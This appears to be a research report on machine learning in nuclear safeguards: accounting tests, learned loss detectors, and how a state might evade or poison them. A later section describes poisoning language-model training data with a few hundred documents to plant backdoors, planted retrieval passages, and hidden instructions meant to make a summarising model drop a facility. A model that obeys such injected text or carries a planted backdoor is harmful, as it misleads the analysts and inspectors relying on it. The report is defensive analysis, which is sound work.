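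Many safeguards models have high reported accuracy, but this can be misleading because their developers have usually tested them on readings that nobody was trying to falsify. Branney and colleagues describe an early proof of concept in which Savannah River and Sandia National Laboratories invented readings from more than 50 sensors at an imaginary facility and wrote rules that labelled each set of readings as normal operation, misuse or diversion. Several models learned to assign the same labels with more than 99% accuracy, but that score only measures how well they reproduced the researchers' rules on invented data.

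The researchers derived the labels from the readings, mainly from the sum of the sensor signals. The models therefore only had to learn a rule that the researchers had written, and the data contained all the information needed to learn it. The researchers included signs of diversion, such as changes in mass, but their imaginary sensors reported those changes accurately. An operator hiding a diversion would try to remove those signs. The project aimed to replace expensive authenticated systems with many cheap sensors, so a test against false readings would have been particularly useful.

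A similar question applies to measurements of uranium enrichment. A gamma spectrum shows how many gamma rays a detector receives at each energy, which depends partly on how enriched the uranium is. The IAEA is adopting the M400 as its main instrument for measuring enrichment in the field, according to *Data-driven optimization of pixelated CdZnTe spectrometers for uranium enrichment assay* (2025). The study used data-driven optimisation to shorten the measurements, which would let inspectors check more items per visit.

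In *Machine learning framework for predicting uranium enrichments from M400 CZT gamma spectra*, Bae and Hu used a large collection of measured spectra and simulation software to develop a machine-learning method for estimating enrichment. Using measured spectra makes a model more likely to work with real containers and background radiation, but it does not show how the model would respond if an operator deliberately changed what surrounded the uranium during a measurement.

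Changes in sensor data can greatly reduce a model's performance even when nobody is trying to deceive it. *Using machine learning to automate seismoacoustic process monitoring* (2026) describes models that use sound and vibration to monitor a machine that chops up fuel elements. On sensors that were not part of the training data, the best models had a precision of 53–69%, so 31–47% of their detections were wrong. They also missed 14–47% of what they should have detected.

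As with camera software, a convincing test would need a team that knew how the model worked and tried to deceive it at a cooperating plant. The team would control all the operator's instruments, including while the model learned what is normal, and the IAEA would keep a few authenticated ones. By repeating the test with different numbers and combinations of authenticated instruments, the researchers could measure how much each one adds to the detection probability. The IAEA could then compare each instrument's benefit with the cost of authenticating it.

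## Can material flows stay within what a learned detector accepts?

A state that removes nuclear material from a plant leaves a gap in the plant's accounts, even if operations there look normal. Accounting tests measure that gap directly, and inspectors can calculate the chance of detecting a loss of a given size without guessing how the state would spread it over time. Learned detectors instead flag unusual behaviour. They can use far more data, but in published experiments they often missed losses that their designers had not prepared them for.

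### Why an honest plant's accounts rarely balance

MUF, the gap between the books and the measurements, is rarely zero even when no material has been diverted, because measurements contain errors. *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards* (Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes random from systematic measurement errors. Random errors change from one measurement to the next, so they partly cancel out, and staff can reduce them by measuring again. Systematic errors, such as those from a slightly wrong calibration, persist for some time and push every result in the same direction.

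Suppose a plant measures 1,000 kg of plutonium a year in 100 batches of 10 kg. If each measurement has a random error of 1%, or 0.1 kg, the errors add up to about 1 kg over the year. But if the calibration is wrong by 0.3%, the total is wrong by 3 kg, and repeating the measurements with the same instrument doesn't reduce that error. With twice as many batches, the random error would grow to about 1.4 kg and the calibration error to 6 kg. A significant quantity of plutonium would still be 8 kg. This is why inspectors at large plants depend on accurate and expensive laboratory analysis.

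### A guarantee for any pattern of losses

Suppose inspectors calculate MUF every month for a year and add up the twelve results. Each month's closing inventory is the next month's opening inventory, so the inventories in the middle cancel out, leaving only the first and last inventories and the year's receipts and shipments. If 8 kg is removed during the year, the total rises by 8 kg on average, whether the state takes it all in March or a little every week.

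To limit false alarms to 5%, inspectors set the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard errors above zero. Their chance of detecting a loss is then

$$\text{detection probability} = \Phi\left(\frac{M}{\sigma} - 1.645\right)$$

where $M$ is the total loss, $\sigma$ is the standard error of the total MUF, and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a normally distributed quantity with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 falls below $x$. With a standard error of 3 kg, the threshold is 4.9 kg, and inspectors detect a loss of 8 kg about 85% of the time. With a standard error of 4 kg, the figure falls to 64%, and with 6 kg to 38%.

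Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, proves that no test of the same balances can guarantee more than the formula gives. He shows that the state does best to spread its loss in proportion to how much each balance contributes to the uncertainty of the total. Even the best possible test only matches the formula against that pattern. Another test might do better against a different pattern, but the state doesn't have to choose it.

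The proof covers any decision rule, so a neural network that received only these balances would have the same limit. It would need additional data, such as tank levels or temperatures, to guarantee more.

The guarantee depends on inspectors knowing the size of the measurement errors, which Avenhaus assumes are normally distributed. He also leaves out verification of the operator's figures. An operator who could falsify every measurement could make MUF equal zero, so the IAEA has to repeat some of the measurements itself.

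To compare other tests, suppose inspectors calculate only two balances a year, each with a standard error of 2.55 kg, and the total has a standard error of 3 kg. The total's standard error is smaller than it would be for two unrelated balances because both use the mid-year inventory. If staff measure that inventory 1 kg too low, the first half of the year appears to have lost 1 kg and the second half to have gained it, so the errors cancel in the total.

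The table gives the probability of detecting a total loss of 8 kg. All three tests have a false-alarm rate of about 5% for the year.

| Test | All in the first half | 4 kg in each half | All in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for the year | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Each half-year separately | 89% | 62% | 89% |
| Weighted to detect a loss in the first half | 95% | 70% | 26% |

The weighted test is the best choice if the state takes all the material in the first half of the year, but by far the worst if the state knows about the weighting and waits until July.

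### The price in timeliness

A test on the year's total cannot raise an alarm until the year is over. If the state removed 8 kg in January, it could have almost twelve months to use the material before any alarm. Testing each half-year separately would usually detect that loss in July, but the guaranteed chance of detection would fall from 85% to 62%, because the state could split the loss evenly between the two halves.

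Avenhaus treats this as a conflict between secure and timely detection. Inspectors should test the total if a diversion is spread over many periods and test after every inventory if it is abrupt, but they don't know in advance which they will face. He also points out that somebody has to decide how much more valuable it is to detect a loss one inventory earlier, because statistics cannot determine that.

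Inspectors who want earlier warning can use a sequential test, which they update after each balance. A common one is Page's trend test, which adds up departures from the expected balance and raises an alarm if the total grows too large. Closing the balance more often gives earlier warning, but Shoman and colleagues note that doing so too often increases false alarms.

The IAEA could also run both kinds of test and divide the permitted false alarms between them. If the test on the total used four of the five percentage points and the standard error were 3 kg, it would still detect an 8 kg loss 82% of the time. The remaining point could go to a sequential test or a learned detector. The 82% rate would hold even if the state knew how to evade the additional detector, so this is much safer than replacing the test on the total with a learned model.

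### Judging a test by the state's best reply

The conflict between inspector and state is an inspection game. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes such a game as a mathematical model in which an inspector verifies that another party obeys legal rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and detect any that occur, while a violator chooses its actions to avoid detection. An inspector should therefore judge a test by how it performs against the state's best reply. By that standard, the three tests in the table score 85%, 62% and 26%.

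In the 1982 model, the state gains from a successful diversion and loses if inspectors detect it. If it ignores the small loss from false alarms and cares only about the average outcome, an 85% detection probability deters it unless the gain is more than about 5.5 times the loss from detection. At 64%, diversion is worthwhile if the gain is 1.8 times that loss, and at 26%, a gain of little more than a third of the loss is enough.

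Critics objected that nobody could estimate such gains and losses. Avenhaus answered that inspectors don't need these estimates to choose a test. Once inspectors fix the false-alarm rate, they try to maximise the detection probability and the state tries to minimise it. The gains and losses still affect whether the state diverts material, but not which test is best.

Avenhaus used the same reasoning to criticise another researcher's test for equal losses in every period. Such a test suits an operator looking for a leak, but he doubted its value against deliberate diversion, because a state has no reason to remove the same amount each period.

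A test with a guarantee also doesn't depend on secrecy. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses inspectors who announce their strategy and commit to it. If the IAEA announced its threshold for the total MUF, the state would learn that it had a 15% chance of escaping detection, but it could not improve those odds by changing the timing. In contrast, a learned model might have a blind spot that the state could exploit once it knew the model.

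*A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (2016) combines a game between an inspector and a state with a simulated centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. The inspector chooses from measures based on current IAEA practice, within a limited budget, and the state chooses from a list of ways to misuse the plant. For each pair of choices, the simulation calculates the probability of detection and weights it by the amount and usefulness of the material the state would obtain. This tests a safeguards plan much better than a single scenario would, but the simulated state can only choose from the researchers' list.

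### Learned detectors and losses they have not seen

Shoman and Cipiti write in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Nuclear Safeguards* that the IAEA is interested in doing without on-site laboratories at nuclear facilities. Sandia, PNNL and Oak Ridge have worked together on learned detectors that might make this possible. In *Applied machine learning for next generation nuclear safeguards* (2020), Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues report "various levels of success" across a wide range of methods. They write that such methods can outperform traditional safeguards but are hard for operators to interpret and need much more development.

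In the 2021 study, researchers from Sandia and PNNL used a simulated reprocessing plant, because data from real plants are expensive and scarce. They trained neural networks to predict how several parts of the plant behave in normal operation. A second program, an isolation forest, looked for unusual prediction errors. It repeatedly split the data at random points, and a reading that was isolated after only a few splits counted as unusual. The system raised an alarm if it found many unusual readings within a short period.

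Shoman and colleagues report that this approach outperformed traditional accounting, but only after they solved several practical problems. As a loss shrinks below the measurement uncertainty, the detector flags fewer readings and eventually none. Small losses still add up in the total material unaccounted for (MUF), so a state that took material slowly might evade this detector and still face the test on the year's accounts.

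Later assessments were less favourable. *The Power of Priors* (Shoman and Honnold, 2022) concluded that detectors trained only on normal data would probably perform worse than existing accounting in most cases, although it found direct comparisons difficult. In his 2024 overview, Shoman wrote that good results required particular sensor calibrations and experimental set-ups. *Impact Of Safeguards Measurement Errors On Deep Neural Networks* (Shoman and Burr, 2021) identified random and systematic measurement errors as a difficulty not found in the usual machine-learning research problems.

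Developers can get better results by including examples of losses in the training data, but they have to choose which losses to include. Shoman and Honnold tested what happens when a state removes material in a way those examples don't cover. They simulated an enrichment plant and the readings from its On-Line Enrichment Monitor, then trained a standard classifier on one pattern of loss at a time and tested it on three.

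The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. A high score requires few false alarms and few missed detections. The scores are not detection probabilities, and Shoman and Honnold use them only to compare training methods.

| Losses in the training data | No loss | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
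| Pattern 2 only | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Pattern 3 only | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Small losses, the same at every location | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Large losses, the same at every location | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Small random losses | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Large random losses | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Random losses, "chaos" scheme | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

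The first row shows why a high score on simulated diversions can be misleading. A developer who tested the classifier only on pattern 1 would report a score of 0.99, but a state that used pattern 3 would almost certainly escape detection, because the classifier had learned to recognise one particular loss rather than material loss in general.

The last five rows show results for artificial losses that the researchers designed to make the classifier less specialised, without trying to make the losses realistic. Most of these schemes helped, but the best choice depends on how one compares them. Averaged over the three patterns, small uniform losses and large random losses score almost the same, at 0.57 and 0.55. But if the state chooses the pattern, only the lowest score matters, and that is 0.45 for small uniform losses and 0.06 for large random ones.

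The score of 0.45 is the lowest of only three, and a state may have hundreds of options. Shoman called the use of artificial losses promising but said it needed further validation.

Some scenarios are also too easy to test a detector well. In another project in Shoman's overview, a learned model detected simulated misuse of a pebble-bed reactor, whose fuel circulates through the core in small balls. The misuse changed the gamma spectrum so much that he thought machine learning might not be necessary. When a detector scores highly, its developers should therefore check whether a simple threshold would have done as well.

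### A simulated diverter that learns

Researchers can reduce their own influence on the test by training a second program to find diversions the detector misses. Matthew Dunbrack did this at the Georgia Institute of Technology for a detector of antineutrinos, particles that fission products emit as they decay. Uranium and plutonium produce antineutrinos in different numbers and with different energies, so a detector near a reactor might reveal whether plutonium is missing from the core.

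Antineutrinos have an unusual advantage for safeguards, which Anna Erickson, who supervised Dunbrack's research, described in a 2019 Georgia Tech announcement: "You cannot shield antineutrinos." But the state runs the reactor and influences how many antineutrinos the reactor produces. Removing a fuel assembly and running the remaining fuel differently could affect the signal in opposite directions.

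*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Antineutrino-Based Nuclear Reactor Safeguards* (Dunbrack, 2024) describes two programs trained against each other. The first chose how to alter a simulated reactor to divert material. Software calculated the resulting antineutrino signal, and a classifier tried to distinguish it from the signal of a reactor with no diversion. The second program adjusted the classifier's training to better detect the diversions the first had chosen. Each program learned while the other was held fixed.

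The diverter's reward depended on the gap between the classifier's detection probability and a target that Dunbrack set. The targets were higher for diversions that needed little technical capability, because the IAEA might detect more elaborate ones by other means. The diverter began with 100 random attempts, then learned from the results and gradually settled on a small set of choices.

The classifiers became only "semi-robust", Dunbrack's term for detecting some diversions well but not all. They also did not perform as well as statistical classifiers. During its first round of learning, the program that adjusted the classifier had little effect on the diverter's reward, so the defence hardly improved in response to the attack. Dunbrack and two colleagues had earlier trained models on a small batch of diversions and found that those models were also only semi-robust and were poorly prepared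 for the riskiest scenarios.

This is evidence against relying on that particular detector, but it doesn't show that learned models necessarily perform worse than statistical methods. The software's only built-in learned classifier was a perceptron, one of the simplest types, which weights its inputs and adds them up. The comparison may also have favoured one statistical method, the likelihood ratio, which compares the data with both the honest signal and the signal expected from the specific diversion. A real inspector would not know the diversion signal. The chi-square test, also included in the software, needs only the honest signal.

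The diverter can also only search among the options that the researchers give it. Any weakness it finds is real within the simulation, but if it finds none, a state with more options might still succeed. Even so, searching for the worst case is clearly better than testing a few fixed scenarios. In *Breaking In, Building Better*, Shoman (2025) plans a similar contest for the physical security of nuclear facilities, in which one program attacks a design and another improves it.

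Georgia Tech researchers have also studied what detection probabilities the IAEA might require of antineutrino detectors. According to *Summary of the 16th Applied Antineutrino Physics Workshop 2023* (2024), they concluded that the detectors would work best as a complement to other safeguards, whatever the reactor's design. A diverter that fooled the classifier would then still have to account for the missing fuel when inspectors checked the inventory.

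### When a detector learns a false normal

Like detectors trained on camera footage or sensor readings, a material-loss detector may accept a diversion as normal if the diversion was already under way during training. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) proposes a detector for an enrichment plant that would share this weakness, because it raises an alarm only when new observations differ significantly from learned patterns.

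A state could also distort the detector's baseline before it diverts anything. Suppose a process line usually leaves 2 kg of material a year in waste and residues, but the operator runs it wastefully during the training year and leaves 5 kg. Training then sets the detector's baseline for waste at 5 kg. If the operator later runs the line carefully and removes the 3 kg that no longer goes to waste, the amount reaching the product looks normal. Inspectors could still discover the diversion by measuring the waste, and cross-checks between instruments might also reveal it.

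Such poisoning would be hard to prove because the operator would not have to touch the IAEA's computers or falsify any readings from the wasteful year used for training. A new plant might also run erratically just because its staff are inexperienced. No published experiment appears to test whether an operator could deceive a material-loss detector this way.

Material accounting has a firmer baseline, because conservation of mass makes the expected MUF zero at every plant. But inspectors must still estimate the standard error, and a state might try to influence that estimate. Suppose the true standard error is 3 kg, but inspectors estimate 4 kg because the plant measured carelessly in earlier years. They would raise the threshold from 4.9 kg to 6.6 kg, and their chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would fall from 85% to 68%. The IAEA publishes International Target Values for the accuracy of each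 type of measurement. If inspectors use these values, a plant with unusually large errors has to explain them instead of getting a higher threshold.

Learned detectors need an independent baseline that is comparable to the facility's training data. The IAEA could compare that data with the agency's own measurements, records from similar plants or a simulation. Few plants, particularly in reprocessing, are similar enough for a direct comparison, so simulation may be more practical. A simulation can also include losses that would be impossible to stage at a real plant.

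Shoman and Honnold tested how accurate such a simulation has to be. They shifted the average values of some readings in the normal training data, expecting the classifier to perform worse on the true data. The shift made little difference, because the classifier hardly used those readings. They concluded that a simulation might need to represent only the most important readings accurately, which would make it much cheaper to build.

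Their result is less reassuring about a deliberate attempt to bias the baseline, because the researchers happened to shift readings that had little effect on the classifier's output. A state would try to shift readings that strongly affect it. The IAEA could identify those readings before deployment and prioritize authenticating the instruments that produce them.

A simulation also needs information about the plant, and much of it comes from the operator. If the declared design leaves out a pipe or understates a tank's volume, the simulation will have the same error. Inspectors therefore need to check the design on site, ideally during construction, when they can still see the pipes, and again after major changes. They can also ask the operator to run known quantities of material through the process while they watch, then check whether the simulation predicts the measured results.

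Plants change as equipment ages, so developers have to update their models. If they retrain a detector each year on the previous year's data, a state could shift the baseline gradually. An increase of 2% a year might never trigger an alarm from the latest model, but after five years the total would be about 10% above the original baseline. The IAEA could keep running the original model alongside each new version and require an explanation when their results differ.

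## Can declarations and public documents mislead models that read text?

Material accounting cannot reveal a plant that a state never declared. The first sign of such a plant may be a scientific paper, a customs record or a news item, and IAEA analysts need software to help find these documents. A state could try to mislead that software by wording documents so that they attract no interest, planting false ones, or hiding instructions in the text for a language model to follow.

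Planting documents is the method best supported by experiments. Researchers have shown that a few hundred planted documents can corrupt a language model during training. It is much less certain that a state could cause a wrong safeguards conclusion this way, because people still judge what the documents mean.

### What the IAEA reads

Some of the text these models read comes from the state's declarations, particularly the design information for each facility, and the rest comes from public sources. Analysts search scientific papers for work that does not fit the declarations. If a university published several papers on separating plutonium, for example, and the state had declared no such research, the IAEA would have a reason to ask about it.

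Trade records can reveal a purchase that makes little sense for the buyer's stated business. *Signals in the Noise*, a report by NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear risks, describes how illicit traders set up front companies, forge documents and launder money. These traders still leave traces in public data, and the report proposes searching that data with machine learning.

The IAEA still wants outside help with much of this reading. Its 2026 priorities include processing text in many languages on its airgapped network, which has no internet connection, and finding inconsistencies in large volumes of data. They also include tracking nuclear trade and converting documents in different formats into usable text.

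### From web search to ranking

The IAEA has collected public information in its Open Source Information System (OSIS) since the mid-1990s. At first, staff mostly searched the web by hand, saved pages as PDF files and ran scripts to load them into the database. *OSIS 2.0* (Skoeld, Courbon and Spence, 2018) describes the version that the agency launched in early 2018, which collects and formats files automatically. Analysts still decided whether an item was relevant, how to categorise it and who should receive it. Skoeld and colleagues also ask how far automation can go before it makes the process less reliable.

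According to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, staff add relevant items to a library and to files on individual states every day. They also send colleagues a newsletter of highlights each working day, so a false item that got past them could reach many people quickly.

A keyword search finds only documents that contain the chosen words, which is one reason Parada and colleagues want better methods. The IAEA's ranking prototype could let analysts start with the most promising documents. The agency has also shown interest in measuring how similar documents are, which could help analysts spot a new line of research or notice that institutes in two states are working on the same problem.

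*The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) describes models for judging relevance and classifying documents as still in development. Based on the 2025 IAEA workshop summary, the agency probably now uses some machine-learned ranking, but it has not said which model or how often that model misses something important.

Other tools are further from use. *Applying Natural Language Processing Techniques to International Safeguards* describes five techniques in development at three US national laboratories, including a text classifier called NukeLM and a method for working out which papers have the same author.

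Retrieval-augmented generation is still only a proposal. The software would divide the open-source library into short passages and convert each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It would convert an analyst's question in the same way, find the passages with the closest numbers, and give them to a language model along with the question. The analyst could check the answer against those passages, and the IAEA could update the library without retraining the model. Parada and colleagues suggest that language models could also summarise documents and identify possible links between them.

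The workshop summary warns that a retrieval system can still give a wrong answer when it should give none. The summary advises the IAEA to consider smaller, more transparent models for finding and classifying text, which would also reduce some of the risks of deliberate deception.

### Wording that lowers a document's rank

Suppose 10,000 documents arrive in a month and analysts have time to read only the 500 that a model selects. A state would want the model to pass over a revealing paper. The paper's authors might therefore leave out what the work is for, or describe specialised equipment in general engineering terms. They could do this without access to the model and without writing anything false.

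Keyword searches miss papers like this too, and a model that compares meanings may even find a paper that avoids all the usual terms. But if every analyst relies on the same ranking, they will all miss the same papers. Analysts who choose their own search terms may find papers that others missed.

The state would also have to mislead the model across many documents. If a secret programme left traces in 20 public documents, and the model had an 80% chance of missing each one, it would miss all 20 only about 1% of the time. This assumes that the misses are independent, which they would not be if one ministry edited every document. However, a ministry cannot usually edit what foreign co-authors, suppliers and journalists write.

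A state can avoid the ranking altogether by publishing nothing, but the absence of papers can itself be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that the work had become secret. A model that scores documents one at a time cannot detect such a gap, so the IAEA would need a different tool, such as one that tracks how much each institute publishes on a subject and flags a sudden drop.

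### Planted documents in a library

A state could plant a false document to give an innocent explanation for something the IAEA already knows about, or to direct suspicion at a rival. Language models have made convincing text much easier to produce, as image generators have done for false satellite pictures. Andrew Gray wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that research invented by AI is starting to affect academic databases. He warned that this could make scholarly publishing more vulnerable to organised disinformation.

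A large library offers little protection against planted passages about an obscure subject. Suppose a retrieval system holds a million passages and gives the language model the five closest to each question. An analyst asks about a workshop that only two genuine passages mention. Three planted passages about the workshop would fill the remaining places, and the other 999,995 passages would make no difference because they concern other subjects. This would be much harder to do for a well-known reactor that hundreds of genuine documents describe, but an undeclared site is more likely to be obscure, like the workshop.

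The IAEA could reduce this risk by limiting the system's retrieval to documents that experts have already validated, rather than everything OSIS collects. The agency should also group copies of the same story. If ten news sites repeat one ministry's press release, a language model may present the ten passages as independent support, even though they all come from one source.

False text can also mislead a tool with a narrow task. Argonne National Laboratory's *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* examined how well language models identify locations from public text. Ambiguous place names, imprecise descriptions and misinformation often made the results less accurate. The researchers concluded that the models could speed up the work, but that people needed to systematically check their output against reliable geographic data.

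### Poisoned training text

Planted text can corrupt a model before the IAEA uses it, because developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of that text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The training data ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To this data they added documents that planted a backdoor triggered by a phrase.

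About 250 poisoned documents were enough, whatever the size of the model. The largest collection was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so if the attack had required a fixed percentage, 250 documents in the smallest collection would have meant almost 11,000 in the largest. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the ratio of poisoned to clean text and how they distributed the poisoned documents. They also found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than the percentage during fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller collection.

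A large research institute could publish 250 documents in a year, so the number alone would not stop a state. The state would still have to get them past the developer's filters and into the training data, and the trigger would have to appear in text that the IAEA gave to the model. In the main experiments, the trigger made the models produce gibberish, which an analyst would notice at once. A state would gain more from a backdoor that made a model quietly play down the state's enrichment research, but these experiments do not show how many documents that would take.

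The fine-tuning result may matter more to the IAEA, because the agency might adapt a general model to nuclear subjects using documents from the states it inspects. The IAEA would at least know which documents it had used, and could repeat the fine-tuning without one state's documents to see whether the model's answers changed.

A ranking model that learns from analysts' decisions could also pick up a bias without any backdoor. Suppose a state's institutes publish hundreds of genuine papers about a metal that has both medical and nuclear uses. Analysts correctly mark them as irrelevant, and the model learns to give papers about the metal a low score. It may then miss the one paper that describes the nuclear use. Similarly, a detector could learn to ignore covered loads if the operator moves them through the hall every day.

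### Instructions hidden in a document

A language model typically receives its developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of text. It cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from material it should only summarise. If a document contains a sentence telling the model to leave a certain facility out of its summary, the model may therefore follow that instruction. NIST's classification of attacks calls this indirect prompt injection. Formatting can hide the sentence from people while leaving it in the file the software processes.

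A relevance ranker only produces a score, so it cannot follow such an instruction, although the extra words might change the score. This is a good reason to follow the workshop's advice and use simpler models where they are adequate. The IAEA could also compare the text stored in each file with the text visible on the page. Any hidden sentence would show up as a difference, and the author would find it hard to explain.

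Developers train language models to ignore instructions in documents, and they can add filters to catch such instructions, but neither measure is perfect. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and a state plants 300 documents with hidden instructions. If the attempts were independent, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one got through. But the filter would also catch about 297 of them, giving the IAEA ample evidence of deliberate deception. A state would probably prefer to make a few attempts that it had already tested on publicly available models. Those tests would be particularly realistic if the IAEA ran one of the same models on its own computers.

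The possible damage depends on what the model can do. If it only writes summaries, an analyst can open the original document and find a facility that the summary left out. An AI agent, which carries out a series of tasks on its own, might also be able to move or delete files. The workshop summary calls for strong guardrails against unauthorised access and data manipulation by agents. Keeping a model offline makes it harder for hidden instructions to leak confidential data, but does not stop them from distorting a summary.

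The IAEA's public descriptions of OSIS, the ranking prototypes and the offline chatbot don't mention any test against planted documents or hidden instructions. The agency could run one on a copy of its library without involving any state. Testers would add false documents, ask analysts to assess an imaginary case with the software's help, and count how often the analysts reached the wrong conclusion. Comparing these results with those of a second group working without the software would show how much of the error came from the software.

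### What a false text has to agree with

A false declaration has to fit evidence that the state did not write. When nuclear material crosses a border, for example, the exporting and importing states both report the transfer. If one reports sending 100 kg of uranium and the other reports receiving 90 kg, the IAEA has a 10 kg difference to investigate, however the reports are worded. An ordinary program can compare the figures, so the agency does not need to rely on a language model that the text might mislead. The check is weaker if the two governments conspire, and it does not cover uranium that a state mines and uses at home.

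Inspectors can compare design information with the building itself, but they could draw the wrong conclusion if they relied on a model's summary of that information. Suppose a declaration says that a valve stays closed except during maintenance. A summary that left out the exception would be misleading even though the declaration was true. Inspectors therefore need the full text when they visit, particularly for the parts of a plant where someone could remove material unnoticed.

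Public documents about an undeclared site are harder to test because there may be no measurements or inspections to compare them with, so much depends on the experts who validate them. Fowler, Bergner and Nitisa (2022) addressed this problem in *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, an IAEA symposium paper written on behalf of Open Nuclear Network, a non-profit programme that analyses nuclear risks. They argued that false information could undermine or even compromise open-source analysis, including that of scientific papers. Their proposals draw on systematic approaches that governments and other organisations already use, and on tools and platforms that help analysts judge whether a source is credible and its content true.

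These proposals fit the IAEA's needs better than much of the work on disinformation, which concerns the general public. In April 2025, for example, Open Nuclear Network's *ONN hosts expert workshop on countering radiological and nuclear disinformation* reported a meeting where 11 experts in fields such as psychology, media and political marketing discussed the audiences that encounter false claims. An analyst needs to know where a document came from and whether independent evidence supports it.

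Another Open Nuclear Network paper at the 2022 symposium showed how analysts can use sources they do not trust. *ONN Participates in the 2022 IAEA Symposium on International Safeguards* describes how the network combined North Korean propaganda and state media photographs with satellite images and outside reports. Even a false document can be useful in such comparisons, because it may show which activity the state felt it had to explain.

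## Which defences hold against an inspected state?

The most dependable defences work even when a machine-learning model has been fooled. Independent evidence, unpredictable visits and random human checks can all expose a violation that the model missed. Authentication is also dependable, but only against changes made after an instrument has recorded the data. Researchers have made models harder to fool, but this protection is mainly against tiny changes to image files, which an operator usually cannot edit.

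### Authentication

An authenticated camera stores a secret key, which is a long number. When the camera takes a picture, it uses the key to compute a digital signature from the picture and its time stamp. IAEA software checks the signature with a second, matching key. If someone changes a single pixel, the check fails, and nobody can compute a valid new signature without the secret key. An old picture of an empty hall also fails if someone presents it as new, because the signature covers the original time.

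The camera sits in a tamper-indicating enclosure, a case that shows a mark or sends a signal if someone opens it. Together, the signature and the enclosure block attacks like those in Sandia's cylinder experiments.

Neither authentication nor a tamper-indicating enclosure stops an operator from rearranging the room before the camera takes the picture. If an operator signs its own readings, the signature shows who sent them but not whether they are true. Authentication is therefore most useful when the IAEA holds the key and has installed the enclosure itself.

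The agency also has to protect pictures after they arrive. It can check each signature again just before the model processes the picture, in case an intruder has altered the file on the IAEA's computers. It can also sign the model and the training data, so that staff notice if someone replaces them. But signed training data can still mislead a model if the operator staged the routine recorded in the data.

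### Training and certifying models

The most widely studied way to make a model more resistant is adversarial training. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered inputs:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \text{average over examples of}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers, $y$ is the correct label, and the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner part searches for the most damaging change $\delta$ no larger than $\varepsilon$, and the outer part adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss from that change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method gives no guarantee because developers can only approximate the inner search. A better attack may find a change that the training missed.

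In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 models trained this way and published up to 2024. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the most resistant model classified 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 75.3% when an attacker could shift every pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range. On larger photographs in 1,000 categories, 30 models averaged 73% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 47% under attack, even though the permitted changes were half as large.

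The resistant models are less accurate than ordinary ones when nobody is attacking them. On the small photographs, the best ordinary model reached 99.5% accuracy, and the most resistant one made about 13 times as many errors. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but the resistant models also scored an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the test. For the IAEA, such a loss would mean more false alarms, more missed cylinders or both.

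*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) recounts that many published defences have failed under adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with the defence in mind. Even a fair test can mislead if it covers only one kind of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten resistant models with three measures of a change's size, and reports that using several measures reveals failures that a single one misses.

Certification does provide a guarantee. A certificate proves that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer for a particular picture. One way to obtain certificates is to build a model whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate, $L$. The guaranteed size is then

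$$r = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

where $s_1$ is the highest score and $s_2$ the second highest. If $L$ is 1 and the model scores "cask" at 3.0 and "crane" at 1.6, $r$ is about 0.99. To measure the size of a change, one squares the change in each pixel value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the picture and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and it needs much more computing.

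*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best current results for the first method on photographs in 1,000 categories, using models of up to two billion parameters. One model classified 57.0% of unaltered photographs correctly and was both correct and certified against changes of size 0.14 on 41.2%. Another, trained to withstand larger changes, was correct on 41.0% and certified against changes of size 1 on 22.4%.

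A change of size 1 is still tiny. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 colour values. An attacker who spread the change evenly over all of them would shift each by less than one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. A sticker that covered 50 by 50 pixels and shifted every value there by half the brightness range would make a change of size about 43, far outside the guarantee.

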